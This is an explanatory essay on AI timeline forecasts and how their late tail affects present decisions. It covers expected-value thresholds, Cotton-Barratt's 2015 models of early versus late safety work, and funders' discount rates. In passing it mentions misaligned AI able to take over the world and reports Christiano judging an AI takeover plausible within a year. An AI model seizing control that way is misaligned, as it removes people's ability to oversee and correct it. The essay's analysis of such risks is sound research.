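# When long AI timelines stop mattering for decisions made today

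## What timelines say, and how their late part can drop out of a decision

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It is usually a probability distribution over years rather than a single date, with some chance that the milestone comes in 2027, some chance that it comes in 2028, and so on past the end of the century. Nearly every published timeline has a long late tail, meaning that some of the probability lies well beyond the median year. Even people who think AI will probably transform the world within a few years leave some chance that it will take decades.

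The tail matters to anyone who has to make a choice now, such as a researcher picking a problem, a foundation deciding how fast to spend its money, a government writing a rule, or a student deciding whether to start a doctorate. Some of these choices are worthwhile mainly if advanced AI comes late, others mainly if it comes soon. The late possibility sometimes deserves more weight than its probability alone would suggest, and in quite a few cases it deserves none.

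### Reading a timeline

In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord analysed AI timelines in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His main example was Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. The most likely single year (the mode) in his forecast was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. The median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

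These numbers are so far apart because the distribution is skewed to the right. The milestone can't arrive in the past, which limits how early it can come, but nothing limits how late. People who hear only "2030" will probably picture 2029 to 2031. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood the whole forecast would sum it up as having no idea when the milestone will arrive, which understates the information in the forecast but is less misleading than the median. The forecast gave a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Planning only for the most likely term would have meant preparing for a scenario with about a one in three chance.

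A forecast's milestone matters as much as its year, and three milestones recur. Automated AI research is when AI systems can do all the work of human AI researchers. Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation; Ord's version would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and forecasts of it have the widest spread. A commenter on the forum copy of *Broad Timelines* noted that Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were 168 years apart, at 2027 and 2195. For Eli Lifland, his co-author on *AI 2027*, the gap was 137 years.

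Some forecasters expect these milestones in quick succession because automated researchers could build better successors, which could build better ones in turn (recursive self-improvement). Others expect a long wait between them. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspected that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe expect human-level AI very soon but think AI will not transform the physical world for a very long time. Two people who both expect human-level AI in five years can therefore disagree by decades about when it will change the things they care about.

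The wording of a survey question can shift a forecast by decades. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do all tasks and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so part of that gap probably reflects how people respond to questions rather than anything about AI. Anyone using the tail of a survey forecast therefore needs to know which question produced it.

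The milestone that matters for a decision is the one after which it would be too late to act. Ord chose a loose definition for this reason. A critic in the comments on *Broad Timelines* objected that the example thresholds differ from one another and that people will dispute for years whether AI has crossed them. Ord agreed that the definition was vague, but replied that its purpose was to estimate a deadline, such as the date by which somebody must have solved alignment. A precise milestone, such as the replacement of 99% of remote jobs, would need a further forecast to connect it to that deadline. It would also draw attention to the last 1% of jobs, which people may reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. Ord's reply seems right for planning, but a loose definition makes forecasters less accountable, because a forecast can't be scored if people can't tell when the threshold has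 been crossed.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed considerably. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, the policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2025) recalled that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and that preparation should therefore begin. People with long timelines answered that nothing pointed to it in the next 30 years or so. As late as 2016, Toner noted, one author wrote 8,500 words defending a chance of just over 10% by 2036. By 2025 the range from industry leaders to traditional sceptics had shrunk to somewhere between three and twenty years, so the sceptics' timelines were now roughly what had earlier been called short.

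One reader of Toner objected that this convergence had happened in technology circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed at the idea that AI might soon do their jobs. But forecasters' estimates have moved, which leaves "late" without a fixed meaning. It could mean 2030 to one person and 2060 to another, so anyone whose decision depends on the tail of a timeline has to specify which years they mean.

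Ord's distribution for transformative AI, as of March 2026, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval running from 3 to 100 years ahead. Ord argues that everyone should hold a similarly broad distribution, first because informed people from different fields disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast is giving very little chance that their peers see the matter more clearly, when by symmetry the peers do so about half the time. Ord's second reason is that most of those peers hold broad distributions too. Forecasts made in 2023 by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil had very different medians but overlapped heavily, and Ord suggests that averaging the three would be a reasonable approach.

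An equally weighted average of three forecasts gives late arrival at least a third of the probability that the most sceptical forecast gives it. If one expert puts 60% on arrival after 2040 and the other two put 0%, the average is 20%. Anyone who defers to a mixed panel will therefore keep a substantial probability of late arrival as long as one respected member does. This approach assumes that the panel's members are equally good judges. That assumption is its weak point, and evidence on it emerged in the autumn of 2026.

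On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best humans without AI. This is close to automated AI research as defined above. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. That leaves 35–65% for 2028 or later, so even this forecast has a sizeable late part for a milestone beyond AI research.

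Most of the revision came from a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from these figures. Three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

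The group then projected the milestone's date in four ways. A straight-line extension of recent progress in research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) reaches it by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's own reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. In the group's full model, the runs that match METR's estimate have a median of February 2027. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because all four rely on information from one company over about one year.

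The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had announced in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Any chance that governments or companies hold development back therefore makes a late arrival more likely than the forecast implies.

The clearest figures for how much probability the group left for the 2030s also come from August. In the model, coding had a 70% chance of being fully automated by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead thought this too confident, mostly because the model might have left things out, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. That left a 20% chance that AI would still not have automated coding, an easier milestone than research, by 2035. The November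 evidence presumably reduced that chance.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions before. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. About three months later, the group reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group based each revision on evidence, and it deserves credit for changing its mind in public. But someone who reworked a five-year plan after every update would have planned for later automation and then for earlier automation within a year.

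Other informed people read the November evidence differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Paul Christiano, formerly head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute, is among the more alarmed. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports that Christiano considers an AI takeover plausible within 6 to 12 months but stresses that timelines are highly uncertain.

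The most detailed dissent comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's findings concern how much AI speeds up AI research, not whether automated research leads quickly to AI that outdoes experts in every field. People with long timelines have always disputed that step, arguing that progress in other fields needs data that somebody has to go out and collect. Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to use the newest AI instead of a much older model, which by the same arithmetic implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The two surveys covered different companies and compared different things, so the discrepancy doesn't refute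 METR, but it does show how much the November revision depends on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have been more accurate so far. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more optimistic than most predictions, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize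 problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

These misses should move probability from the tail towards the near years, but by less than their number suggests. Most of them share one cause, a general trend in capabilities that ran faster than expected over one short period, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen. Most of the slow forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd, who had agreed with them, finds none.

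In the original March 2025 article, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Todd made a separate argument about the tail. He argued that the growth in computing power and research staff behind recent progress can't continue at the same pace much beyond 2030, because money, electricity and chips will run short, so either the milestone comes by about then or progress slows.

A drop in the yearly chance of arrival can make the tail of a timeline much heavier, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance that AI arrives, in any year that begins without it, is 20%. Then the probability that it has still not arrived by the end of 2045 is 0.8 to the power of 19, or about 1.4%. Now suppose the yearly chance drops to 3% after 2030. The probability of no arrival by the end of 2030 is 0.8 to the power of 4, or about 41%, and the probability of no arrival in the following fifteen years is then 63%. Multiplying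 the two gives a 26% probability that AI has not arrived by the end of 2045. The two forecasts are identical for the first four years, but the second has a tail eighteen times as heavy, so a forecast with short timelines can still have a fat tail.

AI's effects may also come late because society changes slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however fast AI discovers it. They also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Such tests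 go out of date quickly, but the claim about institutions is more durable and is consistent with the lack of effects on GDP and employment so far.

Ord's forecast and the AI Futures Project's are thus partly about different events, since Ord is forecasting a change in civilisation and the November headline concerns AI research. This doesn't explain all of their disagreement. Ord gives a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years of March 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a 35–65% chance of AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028 unless the world takes a long time to respond. A reasonable reader of the evidence would now give a small probability to AI research being automated later than the mid-2030s, and a much larger one to society being transformed later than that.

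### Probability times leverage

Probabilities alone do not settle what to do. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which comes from multiplying, for each scenario, its probability by the good the action would do there, and adding up the results:

expected value of an action = Σ (probability of scenario × leverage of the action in that scenario)

Leverage means how much good an effort does if a particular scenario happens, regardless of how likely that scenario is. People often confuse leverage with likelihood. Ord observes that those who stress the next few years often mean that an early arrival would matter enormously and has a decent chance, while those who stress later decades mean that a later arrival is more probable. Both groups can be right while sharing the same probability distribution over arrival dates.

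Leverage may well be higher in early scenarios. Ord recommends that governments and academics hedge, giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its raw probability warrants, because the world would be least prepared for it. In the leading comment on *Broad Timelines*, the commenter goes further and argues that most people in the field should focus on early arrival. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. Early scenarios are also riskier, which the commenter thinks gives most efforts more to achieve. Ord's answer is that some projects compound, so having more time can multiply their value many times over. Which of them is right depends on the project, and the rule allows for both.

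In a simple example, option A is work aimed at an early arrival of AI, which yields 10 units of good if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late. Option B is work that needs time, which yields nothing if AI comes early and 12 if it comes late. If *p* is the probability of a late arrival, A is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 10 − 6*p*, and B is worth 12*p*. B is better when 12*p* exceeds 10 − 6*p*, which happens when *p* is above 10/18, or about 0.56.

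So even when a late arrival is as likely as an early one, A is still the better choice, by 7 to 6. If B's late payoff were 100, B would be better once *p* passed 10/106, about 0.09. With a late payoff of 3, B would be worse at every value of *p*, because A does better in both scenarios.

| Probability of late arrival | Option A | B, if it yields 12 late | B, if it yields 100 late | B, if it yields 3 late |
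|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 80 | 2.4 |

Suppose A is better than B by *a* if arrival is early, and B is better than A by *b* if arrival is late, where *a* and *b* are both positive. Then B is the better choice when *p*, the probability of late arrival, is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the first version, *a* is 10 and *b* is 8.

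Published forecasts fall on both sides of these thresholds. Those of Lifland and colleagues leave a 35–65% chance that the automation of all white-collar work comes after 2027. That range includes 0.56, so people within one small group could reasonably choose differently. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of coming within five years. If "late" means anything after that, *p* is about 0.8 and B is clearly better. Halstead's August forecast gives a 20% chance that coding automation comes after January 2035. At that probability, A is better than the ordinary B, but B would be better if its late payoff were 100. With that payoff, B is the better choice whether the chance of late arrival is 20% or 60%, so it would be more useful to check whether the payoff is really 100 than to refine the forecast.

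### Four reasons why the tail can drop out

The late tail can be left out of a decision when accounting for it would not change which option is best. Under the formula, this can happen in four ways.

**The tail is too improbable.** If *p* is below the threshold, A is the better choice and the late scenario doesn't affect the decision. The threshold depends on the payoffs. A 20% tail is far too small to justify the ordinary version of B, but it is more than twice what B needs when it would yield 100. Small probabilities need special care because tails of 5% and 15% feel similar but fall on opposite sides of the 0.09 threshold. The start date chosen for "late" also matters, since moving it from 2030 to 2045 can make a probable scenario remote without any new evidence.

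**Little of the work done now would still count.** Work aimed at a distant arrival may be obsolete by the time AI arrives. Its transfer is the share of its value that survives. If AI arrives late, B yields 12 with full transfer. With a transfer of one half, it yields 6, which lowers *b* to 2 and raises the threshold to 10/12, about 0.83. With a transfer of one third, it yields 4, the same as A, so at or below that level no probability of late arrival can make B the better choice.

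Ord's sketch of 2035 suggests why work done today might lose value by then. Different people will hold power, different companies may lead, and AI may be built on different technology. There were no large language models nine years before Ord wrote. Work fitted closely to today's models or officials will lose more value than work on questions that would arise with any advanced AI. A can also become obsolete, and its late payoff of 4 already allows for this, so the comparison depends on how much value each option loses relative to the other.

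**The same action is best either way.** B can keep its full value in the late scenario and still lose because A does even better. If B stays at 12 and A's late payoff rises from 4 to 13, A wins whether AI comes early or late, and the person choosing can ignore timelines. The leading commenter on *Broad Timelines* holds a similar view, expecting work focused on early arrival to generally transfer well to late scenarios, and better than late-focused work transfers to early ones. If that holds across most of the field, the tail doesn't affect most of its decisions. This expectation is based on experience, not measurements, and it is less plausible for efforts such as founding a research field, whose whole value comes from years of growth.

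Similar reasoning applies to plans as well as projects. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that assumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. A plan that passes both tests already accounts for the tail, so refining the forecast doesn't improve it.

**The work can wait without loss.** Suppose there are two periods of work, one now and one in the early 2030s, and the second takes place only if AI has not yet arrived. Suppose also that each option's payoff if arrival is late is the same whether it is done first or second. Doing A first and B second yields 10 if arrival is early and 4 + 12 = 16 if it is late. Doing B first yields nothing if arrival is early and the same 16 if it is late. Since the order makes no difference in the late scenario, even a small chance of early arrival is enough to favor doing A first. A person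 can therefore believe that late arrival is 90% likely and that B is the more valuable work in that scenario, and still be right to do A first.

Postponing work that helps only in late scenarios differs from the waiting that Ord warns against. Ministers who put off preparing for an early arrival until forecasters agree will probably still be waiting when it comes, and by then they will have only the crudest responses left. Postponing work for late scenarios doesn't carry this danger, because each year that passes without transformative AI is evidence for those scenarios.

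But delaying B often reduces its value. If B loses half its value by starting in the 2030s, doing A first yields only 4 + 6 = 10 in the late scenario, compared with 16 for doing B first. The threshold is then 10/16, about 0.63, and the tail affects the decision again. How much B loses depends largely on whether money and staff can make up for a late start. They can't for serial work, whose stages must follow one another. A research field that needs ten years to mature and starts in 2033 will be ready in 2043, whatever anyone spends on it, which is too late if AI arrives in 2040.

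## The Oxford calculation of 2015: is work on early or late arrival worth more?

Before large language models existed, researchers at Oxford were asking which work can wait. In July 2014, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when an hour spent on preventing human extinction, or some equally permanent disaster, does the most good. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the university's Future of Humanity Institute followed in 2015 with a simple calculation that shows how the less likely scenario can deserve more of today's work.

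### Build first, research later

Ord argued for waiting because of nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the less anyone knows about its form, its likelihood or what would help against it. He imagined someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. That person might later find that AI was not the largest risk, that this part of the problem was not the critical part, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy would have achieved more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

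Four considerations favour starting early. Course setting means finding the right direction, and a correction helps more the sooner it comes. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or running an organisation better, helps for longer if it happens sooner. Growth means using work now to obtain more work later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord guessed that an hour of early movement building could bring in a hundred later hours, at least until the most easily persuaded people had joined. Serial depth matters for work that must be done in sequence, such as building a skyscraper storey by storey, which has to start early enough to be finished in time. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the examples in the business literature involved a couple of years at most.

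Ord concluded that the following decade should go mostly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, with research on specific risks coming later. Money, influence and committed people lose little value when it is hard to foresee which work will be useful, because they can be redirected to whatever turns out to matter. He made an exception for some early research, such as work to find out whether a risk was credible or to win academic respect for the subject, but valued it mainly for its effects on later work.

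All this assumed plenty of time, since a movement that takes twenty years to grow is of little use if AI arrives in ten. In a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040 overall and 2050 among leading AI researchers. Ord therefore estimated that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

### Why early scenarios are neglected

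*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) started from that possibility. Many people will be able to prepare for an AI that arrives in 2060, but only those working in 2015 and soon after could prepare for one that arrived in 2025. Each of them therefore does a larger share of all the preparation for an early arrival. If returns diminish, each hour of that work also achieves more.

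"Soon" in this calculation meant within 20 years, by 2035, and "later" meant the five decades after that. Cotton-Barratt left out arrivals beyond 70 years because present work would matter less for them. A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the online announcement of the calculation, asked what work aimed at early arrival would look like. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, designing ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case AI could learn them easily. All of these could be worth trying even if they later proved useless. Work aimed at late arrival would include persuading more people to pursue careers in AI safety, which Cotton-Barratt thought could take decades to produce results.

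How fast returns diminish is the main mathematical assumption. In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt considered problems that need a fixed but unknown amount of work and remain unsolved until somebody has done all of it. Suppose nobody knows even roughly how much that is. A simple way to represent such ignorance is to give every doubling of the amount the same probability, between a smallest plausible difficulty *d*₁ and a largest one *d*₂. The chance that a total of *x* units of work will solve the problem is then

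chance of success = ln(*x*/*d*₁) / ln(*d*₂/*d*₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Differentiating with respect to *x* gives the value of one more unit:

gain from one extra unit = 1 / (*x* × ln(*d*₂/*d*₁))

The second factor in the denominator is constant for a given problem, so the value of extra work is proportional to 1/*x*. In an invented example, the difficulty lies somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. The chance of success is then 25% after 100 researcher-years and 50% after 1,000. One extra year adds about 0.11 percentage points after 100 researcher-years and 0.011 after 1,000, so each person's contribution is a tenth as valuable when others do ten times as much work.

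The 1/*x* rule fails when part of the difficulty is known. If a problem requires 1,000 units of routine work plus an uncertain amount more, fewer than 1,000 units cannot solve it, and adding one unit to a hundred achieves nothing. This seriously weakens the case for working on early scenarios, because the formula gives the highest value to work in the scenarios with the least time, and some of those may have too little time or too few people to solve the problem.

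### Two models, two answers

Call the early problem S and the late problem L. Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. The value *v* of a little extra work on S, compared with the same amount on L, is then

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, and *n* is the relevance of present work, which nearsightedness reduces. This relevance is usually smaller for the more distant problem. The last factor, *r*, is the total work on the problem, past and future, by the time AI arrives. It is inverted because of the 1/*x* rule.

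Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios, and of another ratio for the second model, from researchers at the institute. The additional ratio, *h*(L)/*h*(S), compares the work people had done on the two problems by 2015.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(S)/*p*(L) | Probability of early and late arrival | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(S)/*n*(L) | Relevance of present work to each | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
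| *r*(L)/*r*(S) | Total work by the time of arrival | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h*(L)/*h*(S) | Work already done by 2015 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. The researchers thought late arrival was about four and a half times as likely as early arrival, yet in the model extra work on early arrival is about three times as valuable. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the factor of 10 for neglect. Nearsightedness contributes a factor of only 1.5. This is compatible with Ord's guess of under a tenth if research aimed at early arrival was also badly aimed, though somewhat less badly.

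When the total *r* is uncertain, the formula depends on the average of 1/*r* rather than the average of *r*. Suppose the work done before an early arrival is equally likely to total 100 or 1,000 researcher-years. The average total is 550, but the average of 1/*r* is the same as if the total were known to be about 182. Work on a problem is therefore much more valuable if there is a fair chance that few others will work on it.

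The second model makes the opposite assumption about other people. Work attracts more work, and the total on each problem grows exponentially until AI arrives. Adding 1% to all the work done so far then leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. Since success depends on the logarithm of the total, and ln(1.01*x*) − ln(*x*) is the same for every *x*, the benefit does not depend on when AI comes. Later researchers no longer dilute today's contribution, because today's contribution helped to produce them. All that matters besides probability is how much it costs to add that 1%, and it costs more on the problem that has already had more work:

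*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S)

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. In both models, the two kinds of work differ in value by only a small factor, so an unusually good project for one scenario will often be worth more than an ordinary project for the other. Cotton-Barratt also concluded that work for late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts more people and money, and that people doing it should choose projects with that in mind. On this view, Ord's advice applies to late scenarios but not in general. Cotton-Barratt presented the conclusion in favour of more work on early arrival more tentatively, as a serious possibility.

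### How much the answers depend on the guesses

In the first model, work on late arrival is worth more only if late arrival is more than 1.5 × 10 = 15 times as likely as early arrival. In the second, the threshold is only 3 times. If AI is certain to come in one period or the other, these thresholds correspond to late-arrival probabilities of 94% and 75%. The models disagreed because the 2015 median implies a probability of 82%, which falls between the two. Under the first model, someone who gave late arrival an 80% probability would still be right to direct research at early arrival.

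However, the inputs were weakly supported. Five people estimated most of the ratios, without discussing them, and all the estimates came from one institute. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. The second gives 0.17 and 17. Changing just one estimate can reverse a result. If the total work before a late arrival is only 1.4 times as large as before an early one, as one researcher thought, the first model gives 0.46. In the second model, two of the five estimates of past work are high enough to make early arrival the better target. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's might change the conclusion completely.

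The first result also depends on the 1/*x* rule, as Cotton-Barratt warned in the appendix. If the value of extra work falls only with the square root of the total, the factor of 10 for neglect shrinks to about 3.2 and the answer becomes 1.04, almost exactly a tie. If the value falls any more slowly than that, work on late arrival is worth more.

Both models assume that an unsolved problem is equally disastrous whenever AI arrives. In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Delaney pointed out that differences in danger can favor work on either early or late arrival. If AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe overall, the catastrophic cases are probably concentrated in unusually early arrivals, and work should focus on those. If catastrophe is very likely, the futures with a reasonable chance of success may be mostly late ones, and extra effort might do more good there.

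### The same calculation with present forecasts

Forecasts now give early arrival a much higher probability than they did in 2015. The table below uses recent probabilities in both models and keeps the 2015 medians for every other input, to isolate the effect of the new forecasts. In the two rows that use Ord's current distribution, the "later" period extends to 100 years from now.

| Forecast and meaning of "soon" | *p*(S)/*p*(L) | First model | Second model |
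|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 median, within 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord in 2026, within 20 years | At least 1.25 | At least 18 | At least 3.7 |
| Ord in 2026, within 5 years | 0.29 | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| AI Futures Project in November 2026, before 2028 | 0.54 to 1.9 | 8 to 28 | 1.6 to 5.6 |

If "soon" still means within 20 years, work on early arrival is now worth more in both models, by a comfortable margin. Ord's median is twelve years away, so at least half of the probability falls within those 20 years, leaving at most 40% for the rest of the next 100 years.

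A 20-year cut-off no longer separates different kinds of work. Cotton-Barratt chose it because strategies seemed to diverge there, and invited readers to choose another. Few people working on early arrival now count 2045 as early. With a five-year cut-off, Ord's forecast gives almost the same answers as the researchers' medians did in 2015. Work on early arrival is worth clearly more than work on late arrival in the first model and slightly less in the second. On the AI Futures Project's figures, which are for AI able to automate all white-collar work, work on early arrival is worth more in both models, even with a cut-off about a year away.

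The other ratios need updating too, though the 2015 median for the total work *r* may still be about right. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. If the total work on safety grew at that rate, it would be 4 to 28 times as large in 2046 as in 2031. Three of the five estimates from 2015 fall in this range.

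The ratio for past work, *h*, has probably changed much more. In 2015 the median researcher thought that late arrival had received three times as much work as early arrival. Cotton-Barratt's explanation for the lack of early-focused work was that people hate looking silly. Anyone who spent twenty years preparing for an early arrival that never came would seem to have wasted that time. In March 2026, Ord wrote in *Broad Timelines* that people who work professionally on the AI transition already hedge strongly towards early arrival, and may even be betting on it.

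If late arrival has now received half as much work as early arrival, instead of three times as much, the second model with Ord's forecast and the five-year cut-off gives 0.29 × 0.5, or about 0.14. Work on late arrival is then seven times as valuable as work on early arrival. This reversal comes entirely from the change in how work is divided between the two. Nobody seems to have measured the real split, although Delaney suggests doing so, and measuring it could change the answer more than another year of argument about the median date.

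Ord agrees that AI safety as a whole gets less attention now than it will later, and counts this as a reason to do direct work now. This is the kind of neglect in the first model. Whether the people already in the field neglect late scenarios is a separate question, and it matters more to the second model. A person can consistently believe that the world does too little about early arrival and that the next specialist should prepare for a late one.

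### Which assumptions have aged

Both models treat S and L as separate problems, and the second also assumes that growth in work on one does not help the other. Cotton-Barratt called this unrealistic but did not know which way it pushed the result. MacAskill and Taylor observe that direct work on early scenarios also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI comes late. In the second model, with the 2015 medians, a unit of late-focused work is worth 1 and a unit of early-focused work 0.66. If more than about a third of early-focused work also counted as work on the late problem, and no late-focused work counted toward the early one, early-focused work would be the better choice. If the same share counted in both directions, late-focused work would stay ahead at any share below 100%. The case for early-focused work therefore requires showing that it transfers better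 than late-focused work, not just that it remains useful later.

Endless exponential growth is also a poor assumption. Ord had predicted in 2014 that a movement would level off once the people most easily drawn to it had joined. After that, each year adds a large fixed amount of work that would have come anyway, so an early recruit no longer raises the total by a constant percentage, and the benefit of starting early shrinks the longer AI takes. All growth in the second model also comes from earlier work on the problem, whereas much of the recent interest in AI safety probably came from the success of AI itself. Both errors cause the model to overstate the value of late-focused work, as Cotton-Barratt expected it would.

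MacAskill and Taylor accept that early scenarios are more neglected, but argue that a later arrival gives money and staff more time to grow before the critical period and gives people more time to work out a better strategy. Governments and philanthropists will probably be spending more by then, however, which leaves fewer good opportunities for any one person. Cotton-Barratt's second model included the growth in resources, and the first included the dilution from other people's spending, so the disagreement of 2015 continues with better information about the field. MacAskill and Taylor also add a term that Cotton-Barratt omitted, the value of the future if AI does not take over.

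Delaney weighs a similar list, finds the reasons for early focus a bit stronger, and suggests that people act as if AI will come at about the 30th percentile of their timeline. On Ord's distribution, that would be some time between 2031 and 2038. This rule of thumb corrects for neglect in the right direction, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. A single planning date gives a funder no basis for supporting both urgent research for 2029 and a new field for 2045, which is the sort of portfolio Cotton-Barratt had recommended. Delaney concedes that people should specialise, with staff at leading AI companies concentrating on very early arrival and school pupils on later dates.

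The period that Cotton-Barratt called "soon" ends in 2035, and many forecasters now expect transformative AI before then. If they are right, the institute's researchers mostly expected the wrong scenario, and the neglect argument favoured the right one. Ord's advice to build first would still not have failed, because some kinds of growth produced results much faster than Cotton-Barratt allowed for. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance that Ord had not heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. This is one success, chosen in hindsight by someone sympathetic to such projects, and other attempts from those years may have failed, but it shows that a new field can become useful in a decade. A field founded today that took as long would be ready in 2036, and Ord gives only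 slightly better than even odds that transformative AI will not have arrived by then.

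## A funder deciding how fast to spend

Cotton-Barratt's calculation was about work, which, unlike money, can't be saved for later. A foundation that thinks AI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050 can invest its fund, and if the investments do well, it will have more to spend closer to AI's arrival. But by saving money, the foundation is betting that it will have time to spend it.

### How much a late success should count

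People value future benefits less than present ones for two reasons. One is pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it happens later. Many philosophers reject this when other people's lives are at stake, since a death in 2100 is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. The other is the risk that the benefit never comes. Research meant for an AI that would have arrived in 2060 achieves nothing if a pandemic ends civilisation in 2045, and it turns out to be unnecessary if another group solves the problem first.

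At a constant yearly discount rate *d*, a success *t* years away has weight e^(−*dt*). In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) chose a rate of 2%, with no pure time preference. At that rate, a success in 2100, 78 years later, was worth e^(−1.56), or 21%, of a success in 2022. They thought the right rate was almost certainly between 0.5% and 5%. The choice of rate within that range affects the weight of distant successes much more than that of near ones.

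| Yearly rate | Success in 2030 | Success in 2050 | Success in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 87% | 68% |
| 2% | 85% | 57% | 21% |
| 5% | 67% | 25% | 2% |

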